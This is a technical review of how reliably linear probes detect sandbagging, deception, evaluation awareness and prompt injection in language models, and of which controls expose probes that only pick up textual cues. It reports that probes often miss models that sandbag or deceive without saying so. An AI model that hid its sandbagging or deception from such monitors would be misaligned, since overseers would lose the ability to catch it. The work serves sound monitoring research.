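The prompts and reasoning that accompany bad behaviour often describe it. For example, a system prompt may tell a model to fail an exam, or the model may write that it plans to do so. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that, in experiments on sandbagging, sycophancy and bias, filtering out such text lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

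The study also tested the probes on models trained to show the behaviour without mentioning it. For bias, the probes scored 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, they scored 0.51, compared with 0.89. The two conditions used different models, so the missing text may not explain the whole gap. But 0.51 is close to chance, and a sandbagging probe should be able to catch models that sandbag without admitting it.

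Removing text is a fair test only if the behaviour remains when the text is gone. A small 2026 audit, which a single author published as a forum post, shows how this can go wrong. The author's probe for whether a model believes that someone is monitoring it had an AUROC of 1.00. Deleting one tag from the prompt lowered this to 0.50, while deleting a random stretch of text of the same length made almost no difference. The author concluded that the probe was detecting the tag and not the model's belief.

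The probe may well have been detecting the tag, but this test can't show that. The tag was the model's only evidence of whether it was being monitored, so without it even a perfect probe for the model's belief would score 0.50. A better test would give the model the same information in different words, or keep the tag and explain that it no longer means anything.

There is some evidence that probes can detect dishonesty that the text doesn't reveal. *Telling FIBS* trained probes without any examples of models making false claims about themselves, then tested them on eight models that denied their hidden goals. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models. The probes did badly only on a model that sandbagged on maths, where the AUROC was 0.63.

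An instruction to lie can also change how an answer is written, which gives the probe a cue even if it never sees the instruction. Kumar suspects that probes trained on a narrow range of examples rely on hedging, shorter answers and changes in tone. Kumar also tested an idea from human lie detection, that lying takes extra mental effort, and expected deceptive answers to have higher entropy. Their entropy was sometimes higher and sometimes lower, and accounting for it barely changed the probes' scores, so the probes don't rely on it.

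### Obeying an instruction and telling the truth

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* has the most thorough tests for this kind of cue. Three models answered factual questions, first as ordinary assistants and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who thinks the sun goes round the Earth. This produced 8,916 answers, which were checked by hand.

In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so all the false answers came after a character prompt and all the true ones after an ordinary prompt. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second test, the researchers put both true and false answers after the character prompt, so a probe could not use the prompt to tell them apart.

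They also built three tests in which a suspected cue pointed the wrong way. In one, the model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe compared the true answer "(13)", which broke that rule, with the false answer "[11]", which followed it. In another, the false answer was the more probable one, and in the third, it was the one the model's character privately believed.

The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.3 70B, and a high score means that the probe ranked true answers above false ones:

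| What the probe trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | True answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
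| The researchers' new mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The five probes have similar scores in the first column, but two of them fell below chance when the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The probe trained on different replies to the same prompt kept its score, as expected, because the prompt had never helped it in training. But all four older probes in the table strongly favored "[11]" over "(13)". In their training data, truthful replies had usually also followed instructions, and the probes had apparently learned to detect some of both.

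The researchers trained the new probe on true and false statements and on yes–no questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly. The true answer followed the instruction in some examples and broke it in others, so obedience was no longer a reliable cue. Devbunova's paired training uses the same remedy. The perfect score in the last column partly results from this design, as the researchers acknowledge, because the test reverses the relationship they had broken in training. The 0.976 is better evidence, since the probe had never trained on character prompts.

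Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a probe detects lies. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three cue tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt. Some other cue must have caused the low score, and the researchers don't know which.

### Is a flat-earther lying?

The character tests count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A model playing a medieval physician therefore counts as lying when it gives medieval medical advice. The researchers chose this definition for safety, because false advice can do a user the same harm regardless of why the model gives it.

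Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used nearly the opposite definition. They tested two deception probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on answers that weren't meant to mislead anyone. The model made sarcastic remarks about the Mona Lisa, played a game in which only wrong answers were allowed, rehearsed a deceptive line as an actor, or answered as a medieval peasant with the beliefs of the time. The researchers labelled all these answers honest, but the probes often flagged them as deceptive.

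Gupta and colleagues recommend such examples as a check on discriminant validity, since a probe for deceptive intent shouldn't respond to every falsehood. The check suits a probe with that aim, but the two studies call for opposite results on much the same material. In one, the probe should flag the medieval physician, and in the other it should ignore the medieval peasant. A probe can't do both unless it detects some difference between the two that is unrelated to truth.

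Either definition can be right, depending on what the probe is for. A company that offers medical advice would want to know about false answers even if the model gave them in character, while a games company would not. Someone looking for a model that is secretly working against its developers would care about intent. Until a developer has chosen a definition, no test can show whether a "deception" probe has construct validity, because "deception" can mean several different properties.

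### When a cue is good enough

An operator who wants to block malicious prompts may not care which cue a probe uses. Spam filters have worked for years just by counting words. Malicious prompts tend to contain certain words and phrases, and a probe can detect these with almost no computation. It can then send suspicious conversations to a more thorough monitor. If the probe starts flagging harmless questions about Python processes, reviewers will notice and can add such questions to the training data.

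This argument assumes that someone can check the probe's mistakes. False alarms are easy to check because the probe flags them for review. Missed cases are harder, though a random sample like OpenAI's can reveal some. If malicious prompts are fairly common and a reviewer can recognise them, the operator will soon find out when the cue stops working.

The argument is much weaker for behaviour that is rare or hidden. Suppose that a share $h$ of the deceptive answers in a test set lack the usual cue, and that the probe catches a share $c_1$ of the answers with the cue and $c_2$ of those without it. The measured catch rate is then

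$$c = (1 - h)\,c_1 + h\,c_2$$

If a test set has 200 deceptive answers and four of them lack the cue, a probe that catches 95% of the other 196 but none of these four has an overall catch rate of about 93%. A probe that also caught all four would have a rate of about 95%. A test of this size can't reliably distinguish the two probes, even though only the second detects hidden deception. If the test set has no hidden deception, $h$ is zero and $c_2$ has no effect on the score.

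Test sets for deception probably contain few such cases, because the instructions and written plans used to label the examples also leave evidence in the text. A random sample of real conversations wouldn't help much, because a reviewer who reads a well-hidden lie has no more evidence than the probe's developers had.

A monitor that reads text could also catch many of the cases with an obvious cue, though it would cost more to run. The main advantage of looking inside a model is the chance to catch behaviour that doesn't show in its output, and a probe that relies on the text loses that advantage. The sandbagging probes are the clearest warning so far, because they scored high in the unfiltered tests but did little better than guessing on models that never mentioned the behaviour.

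## Applying the earlier controls to detection probes

Developers tested the probes for high-stakes conversations and for cyberattack requests to Gemini far more heavily than most researchers had tested grammar probes. But they mostly used different tests. The table covers the main comparisons in each paper:

| Control | High-stakes probes (McKenzie and colleagues) | Gemini probes (Kramár and colleagues) |
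|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Not among the main comparisons | Not among the main comparisons |
| Untrained model | Not among the main comparisons | Not among the main comparisons |
| Probe complexity | Six ways of combining tokens, compared by AUROC | Linear and larger probes, compared by weighted error |
| Text baseline | Prompted and fine-tuned language models, word counts | Prompted Gemini models |
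| New kinds of data | Six external datasets | Long prompts, rewritten attacks, jailbreaks |

Both groups compared probes of different power, but only to find the best detector. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes using every token did best and that a probe using only the last token did consistently badly, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Neither group penalized probes for complexity, which Voita and Titov's description length does.

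Comparing a probe with a text baseline, such as a large language model that reads the conversation, shows whether the probe is worth using. A second text baseline, a classifier that only counts words, shows how well vocabulary alone predicts the labels. The high-stakes paper has both baselines, while Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with prompted Gemini models and relied on hard negatives to expose vocabulary cues.

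McKenzie and colleagues also measured how much the change of data worsened the probes' performance. Adding 32 labelled examples from the same source as the test data clearly improved the probes, so part of their error came from training only on synthetic texts.

Leaving out random labels may not have been a mistake. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists control-task baselines first among its standards for probing research, but it also defends the sleeper-agent probes, arguing that a safety filter has to detect a behaviour, not explain it. Whether a detector needs a control task depends on what the control could show about it.

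### Shuffling labels prompt by prompt

Hewitt and Liang's control depends on words recurring, so it can't be adapted to a safety probe simply by shuffling the labels "deceptive" and "honest" among the training prompts. Prompts rarely recur. For example, one test set discussed below has 395 distinct texts among its 400 items.

The earlier formula for the best possible control score shows what this does. Suppose each distinct prompt keeps one random label, 2% of the test prompts also occur in training, and guessing is right half of the time. The ceiling is then

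$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.5 = 0.51$$

Every probe will score about 50% on this control, so selectivity can't distinguish a probe that memorises easily from one that doesn't.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, ran a version of this check. They studied prompt injections against Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, used here to operate a web browser. They replayed 80 recorded browsing tasks and inserted one injection into each. When the injection was a banner on the screenshot, a linear probe distinguished the affected steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. A new probe trained on shuffled labels scored 1.000 on those labels and 0.492 on the test examples with their real labels.

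Both results were close to inevitable. The probe received 107,520 numbers per example but had only about 500 training examples, and with that imbalance a linear classifier can fit almost any labels perfectly. Since the shuffled labels had no connection to the real ones, there was no reason to expect the probe to do better than chance on the test tasks.

Li and colleagues take the 0.492 as evidence that memorised noise doesn't explain the 0.998. That is true, but testing on separate tasks had already made this unlikely. Their check wouldn't even catch test examples accidentally copied into the training data, because the copy would have a shuffled label while the test example kept its real one.

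Random labels are more useful for finding mistakes in the procedure. Suppose a researcher accidentally uses the test labels to choose the best of 80 layers. If the researcher randomises all the labels and repeats every step, the best layer will still score above 0.5, because one of the 80 will fit the random test labels by luck. A score near 0.5 is evidence against this kind of leak.

### A cue with perfect selectivity

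A misleading cue can pass this control easily. Suppose that every deceptive prompt in a dataset contains a certain tag and no honest prompt does. One probe detects only the tag, and another detects deception itself. The last column shows their scores on a new test set, in which half of the prompts in each class contain the tag:

| Probe detects | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity | Tag in half of each class |
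|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tag | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Deception | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Both probes have the highest selectivity that a control score of 0.50 allows. Selectivity is high when a probe learns a simple rule that holds for many examples, and a systematic cue is such a rule. Hewitt and Liang designed selectivity to expose a probe that learns thousands of separate facts, so a probe that has learned one wrong fact still scores well.

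The browser study has a real example. Li and colleagues kept the probe that had scored 0.998 and changed what the banner contained, leaving its position, size and colour the same. The AUROCs were:

| Banner | This banner against clean steps | Attack banner against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

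The probe detects a gibberish banner as well as it detects an attack. It seems to respond mainly to the presence of text in a banner, although the 0.718 suggests it also responds to something about the wording. These comparisons use only 20 test tasks and five harmless instructions, and the interval for the gibberish banners runs from 0.327 to 0.647. The gibberish also kept some of the attack's typography, which could be part of what the probe detects. Still, the probe had passed the shuffled-label check despite this weakness.

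### Random labels for positions

A control task can work for detection if the researcher finds something that recurs and might reveal the label. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a study of reasoning rather than unsafe behaviour, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used a token's position in the text. They had a model write out its reasoning, copied one token's activation into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and checked whether the answer was right. They then used a probe to predict from the activation whether copying it would produce a right answer.

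Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting the position. Suppose that copies succeed 80% of the time from early tokens and 20% from late ones, with equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only "early" or "late" ranks a success above a failure whenever the success is early and the failure late, and ties when both are early or both late. Its AUROC is

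$$0.8 \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.80$$

Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls against this. In one, every position gets a fixed random label, just as each word does in Hewitt and Liang's version. In the other, they shuffle the real labels among the tokens at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other connection between activation and label. In the example above, a probe trained on these shuffled labels could still reach 0.80, so a real probe that also scored 0.80 would have a selectivity of zero. The average AUROCs over 25 tasks were:

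| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Labels shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The selectivity was 0.221 and 0.197 with a random label per position, and 0.284 and 0.263 with labels shuffled within positions. The shuffled version is more useful for the doubt about position, because it shows how well a probe could do from the actual success rates at each position, which is not very well. Despite these averages, Qwen's probe failed on questions about causal judgement, where it scored 0.524, with selectivities of −0.021 and 0.042.

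A researcher could do the same for other suspected cues, shuffling the labels "deceptive" and "honest" only among prompts from the same source, or only among prompts with the same format. In the tag example, every tagged prompt is deceptive and every untagged prompt is honest, so shuffling within each group changes nothing. The control score would then equal the real score of 1.00, and selectivity would fall from 0.50 to zero. It would also fall to zero for the probe that really detects deception, which is correct because nothing in that dataset can distinguish the two probes.

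The limitation is that someone has to suspect the cue first. If nobody has noticed the tag, nobody will shuffle within it.

### A strong text classifier as a baseline

A text classifier can find cues that the researcher hasn't thought of. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) turns such a classifier into a formal baseline for studying benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. The probe has to distinguish suspect questions from questions that the model can't have seen. If the two sets differ in wording, the probe can succeed even if the model has memorized nothing.

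Braun therefore trains the same kind of classifier on a deliberately strong set of surface features. It includes the average of the looked-up token vectors, short sequences of characters, simple counts such as length and the share of digits, and how predictable a different language model finds the text. The "excess separability" at a layer is

$$\Delta_\ell = \text{accuracy of the probe at layer } \ell - \text{accuracy of the surface classifier}$$

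This seems like a natural replacement for selectivity, but its false alarm rate can depend on the number of surface features. In simulations without contamination, a test based on the highest excess over all layers raised a false alarm 3% of the time with 96 surface features and 99% of the time with 1,200. The larger set contained equally strong cues, but a classifier with only a few hundred examples has more trouble finding them among 1,200 features, and its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0%. A probe with 65% accuracy would therefore look no better than the small baseline but 8 points better than the large one.

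So a probe may beat the text baseline only because the baseline was hard to train. Adding more features to strengthen the baseline can make it perform worse.

Braun's remedy is to compare layers with each other. If the weights $w_\ell$ given to the layers add up to zero, the baseline cancels out:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(\text{accuracy}_\ell - \text{baseline}) = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,\text{accuracy}_\ell$$

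Subtracting the first layer's accuracy from a middle layer's gives the same result whatever the baseline is. But surface cues can be easier to read at some layers than at others. To correct for this, Braun splits the unseen questions into two groups that differ in surface features, trains probes to separate them, and subtracts the resulting layer-by-layer pattern.

This worked in simulations, but on real models the correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the test statistic did under shuffled labels, depending on how the questions were split. After Braun accounted for this variation, the only significant result went from $p$ = 0.0075 to $p$ = 0.0745, and the study reported no contamination. A control is also an estimate, so subtracting it adds its uncertainty to the result. Papers on detection probes often give an error bar for the probe but not for its difference from the baseline.

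The browser study shows another way a surface baseline can mislead. When the injection was in the page's text or in a tool's output, the probe scored 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier using four simple numbers scored 1.000. One of those numbers was how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, which is zero for every clean step and positive for every injected one, so a perfect score was guaranteed. The probe didn't have access to the clean version, so this number can't explain the probe's score. Stronger evidence against the probe came from harmless text of roughly the same length, which it scored higher than the attacks more often than not (AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362).

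### Gates fixed in advance

Researchers can choose among so many baselines, layers and thresholds that some combination will usually make a probe look better than it is. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, set the requirements before running their main experiment. Their probes used a question's last token to predict whether the model would give inconsistent answers if asked ten times.

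To count as valid, a probe had to reach an AUROC of at least 0.65 at some depth and beat both 20 rounds of shuffled labels and a classifier that used only weighted word counts from the question. A probe on the last token's input embedding also had to score between 0.40 and 0.60, because that embedding contains nothing specific to the question. One combination of model and question set was excluded because this probe scored 0.634.

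Ghosh and colleagues ran a follow-up with 21 depths per model to see how early in the network the signal appears. Twenty-four combinations passed. For factual questions, the probes reached 0.65 at about 7% of the model's depth on average. At that depth, the probe scored below the word-count baseline in 9 of 11 factual cases and in 12 of all 24, with one tie. The early signal may therefore come from the wording of the question rather than from the model registering whether it knows the fact.

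All 24 probes had passed the gate because they beat the word counts at some other layer. Passing supported the claim that the activations contain information beyond what the word counts capture, but not the claim about the layer where that information first appears. A claim about a particular layer requires a baseline comparison at that layer.

Passing the gate didn't guarantee a reliable probe either. One probe that passed had been checked on only 16 examples, and it scored 0.33 on the test data. Ghosh and colleagues advise treating it as noise.

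### Thirty-six ways to describe a test

All these controls keep the training contrast fixed. But many safety probes come from the difference between two kinds of prompt that a researcher wrote, and another researcher would have written different prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much the choice of prompts matters for probes of evaluation awareness.

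Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that probe scores for evaluation awareness rise with model size, while Manek (2026) reported the opposite trend. Each study used a single way of contrasting tests with ordinary use.

Noël wrote six texts telling a model that it was in a test and six telling it that it was in ordinary use. Pairing each with each gave 36 contrasts. The tasks that followed these texts were identical down to the byte, so only the framing differed. For each contrast, the probe was the difference between the average activations, and the test data were 400 other prompts labelled "testing" or "deployment". The score was the one used in the earlier studies:

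$$S = \max_\ell \left|\text{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5\right|$$

A score of 0.2 means that the AUROC at the best layer was either 0.7 or 0.3. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. The correlation was positive for 21 contrasts and negative for 15.

The next table shows three contrasts that share the same description of a test, in which an oversight team is watching the model live. Only the description of ordinary use differs:

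| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher could conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, less aware, or neither, depending on the contrast. The strong negative correlation in the last row comes entirely from the smallest model, since the other three have nearly the same score.

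With four models, correlations this large can easily arise by chance. Noël split the test prompts into halves and calculated each contrast's trend separately on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.776, or an estimated 0.874 for the full set. This shows that the trends don't come from the choice of test prompts, but they could still come from a quirk of one model rather than from model size, because such a quirk would also appear in both halves.

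Two other model families gave similar ranges, from −0.622 to +0.999 for six sizes of Qwen3 and from −0.843 to +0.995 for four sizes of OLMo-2. But the trends were less evenly split between positive and negative. On OLMo-2, 83% of the contrasts gave a positive trend, so the choice of prompt mattered less there than the range suggests.

The probe directions also depended on the framing. Two probes built from the same contrast on different halves of the tasks pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Probes from different contrasts had an average similarity of 0.375, which is an angle of about 68 degrees. Resampling the tasks would therefore make a probe look very stable, even though rewriting one paragraph would change it substantially.

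### More prompts or more test items

Noël used generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to separate differences between the people they test from differences due to the test. Here the models take the place of the people. The reliability of a comparison between models is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{models}}}{V_{\text{models}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{contrasts}}}{k} + \dfrac{V_{\text{items}}}{n} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}}$$

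Here $V_{\text{models}}$ is the variance between the models' average scores, $V_{\text{contrasts}}$ is how much the differences between models vary from one contrast to another, and $V_{\text{items}}$ is how much they vary between groups of test items. $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variation, and $k$ and $n$ are the numbers of contrasts and item groups that the researcher averages over. A reliability of 1 would mean that the comparison reflects only differences between the models.

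With the usual design of one contrast, the reliability on Qwen2.5 was 0.018. Adding unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, because the variation between contrasts wouldn't shrink. Adding unlimited contrasts would raise it to 0.541, still below the conventional standard of 0.80, because the four models' scores span only 0.023 when averaged over the contrasts. In the published results, they span 0.102. If the models differed as much as those results imply, about nine contrasts would be enough to reach 0.80.

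Differences between the models accounted for a small share of the variance in scores in all three families: 0.8% on Qwen2.5, 3.2% on Qwen3 and 13.1% on OLMo-2.

Apparently trivial implementation choices also affected the results. Noël tried 12 versions of the published method, which differed in details such as the layers included and the tokens dropped. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single factor. At one point, a change in the file's line endings reversed the sign of a main result.

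### What a meaningless direction scores

The test prompts were also confounded. A classifier that only counted words separated the "testing" prompts from the "deployment" prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The testing prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts were real requests from users, so this is the confound that Devbunova's format experiments had exposed.

Prompt length alone scored only 0.595, close to what Nguyen and colleagues had found on the same benchmark. A stronger baseline, a classifier using word counts, showed that the labels were almost completely predictable from the words, which the length baseline had not revealed. This doesn't mean that word counts are a better detector than the probe. Noël points out that the word classifier was trained on labels from the benchmark, while the probe wasn't.

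The remaining question was how well a probe would do on this benchmark if its direction meant nothing. Manek had released 204 pairs of prompts, and the original direction was the average difference between the two activations in each pair, $a_i - b_i$. Noël randomly reversed some of the differences before averaging:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ at random}$$

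This keeps the activations and the method but removes the distinction between the two sides. These directions averaged 70% to 116% of the published scores across 200 random draws for each of four models and two prompt formats. In two of the eight cases, the meaningless direction scored higher than the published one.

Such directions score well for two reasons. The score takes the best layer and ignores the sign, so chance variation can only raise it. If a meaningless direction has AUROCs of 0.52, 0.41, 0.56 and 0.63 at four layers, the average is close to chance, but the reported score is 0.13 (0.63 − 0.5). The two kinds of prompt also differ so much in form that their activations are far apart in many directions. Even a random direction at a single layer separated them with an AUROC of about 0.60.

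This makes shuffled labels much more useful than they were in the browser study. Li and colleagues compared one shuffled probe with 0.5, while Noël scored many draws by the same rule and used their spread to judge the published score. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the published score was 0.211. The meaningless directions averaged 0.148 with one prompt format and 0.206 with the other, which put the published score 2.07 standard deviations above the first average but only 0.18 above the second. Manek's released code contains both formats and doesn't record which one produced the published results. None of the four models had a published score at least two standard deviations above the meaningless directions' average in both formats.

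Noël's result shows that the benchmark scores aren't good evidence that the published directions contain information about testing. Noël doesn't conclude that the directions lack this information, since a direction that contains it can still score no better than a meaningless one if the benchmark is easy to separate in other ways.

### The claim that survived

Chaudhary and colleagues had found a correlation of +0.600 between score and size across 15 models. Taking the best layer gives models with more independent layers an advantage, so Noël estimated this advantage and subtracted it. The correlation fell only to +0.561.

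The claim held up after the one correction that was practical to apply, but this is a fairly weak test, as Noël acknowledges. Using the meaningless directions would have been a harder test, but it would have required the original contrast prompts and new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters. No one repeated the 15-model comparison with other contrasts, either.

Chaudhary and colleagues also left the Qwen models out of their main analysis because the small ones scored suspiciously high, which could mean they had seen the benchmark in training. In Noël's experiment, small Qwen models outscored large ones in half of the 36 contrasts. Contamination therefore remains possible, but high scores on small models don't show it.

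Manek's main claim was that the best layer for detecting evaluation depends on model size. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%. The effect of model size may be real, but this method can't locate the best layer precisely enough to show it.

Noël's main calculations depend on only four models, all from one family. The 36 contrasts were designed rather than sampled from what researchers would actually write, so the prompt effect could be larger or smaller in practice. The study also tests only the measurement, so it doesn't establish whether models represent being evaluated.

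Noël also describes a mistake that supports the case for fixing gates in advance. An early version of the analysis required the trends on the two halves of the test data to agree in sign 75% of the time, but they did so only 70% of the time. Noël then changed the rule to count only the strongest quarter of the trends, and the verdict flipped. The final version restores the original threshold and relies on the correlation of 0.874.

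### Matching the control to the doubt

| Doubt | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe memorised labels of things that recur | A fixed random label for each recurring item |
| Test labels influenced training or the choice of layer | Random labels through the whole procedure |
| A suspected cue, such as source or position, predicts the label | Labels shuffled among examples that share the cue, or new examples that separate the two |
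| Wording alone predicts the label | A text classifier, tried at several sizes |
| The scoring rule favours any direction | Many meaningless directions scored by the same rule |
| The result depends on the contrast prompts | Several contrasts, with every score reported |
| Training the model added nothing | An untrained copy of the model |

A claim about detection doesn't need a comparison with an untrained copy of the model, which is needed only for a claim about what the model has learned. Shuffling labels prompt by prompt would also add little to the papers on high-stakes conversations and Gemini, because their test prompts already differ from the training prompts.

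Shuffling within sources would be more informative, especially for the Gemini probes. Their test prompts from ordinary user traffic are all labelled harmless, so shuffling within that source would change nothing, and a probe that recognised ordinary traffic would look as good as one that recognised attacks. The hard negatives are the main protection against this. It is less of a problem for the high-stakes test sets, because McKenzie and colleagues balanced the two classes within each dataset, so recognising the dataset would not help a probe predict the label.
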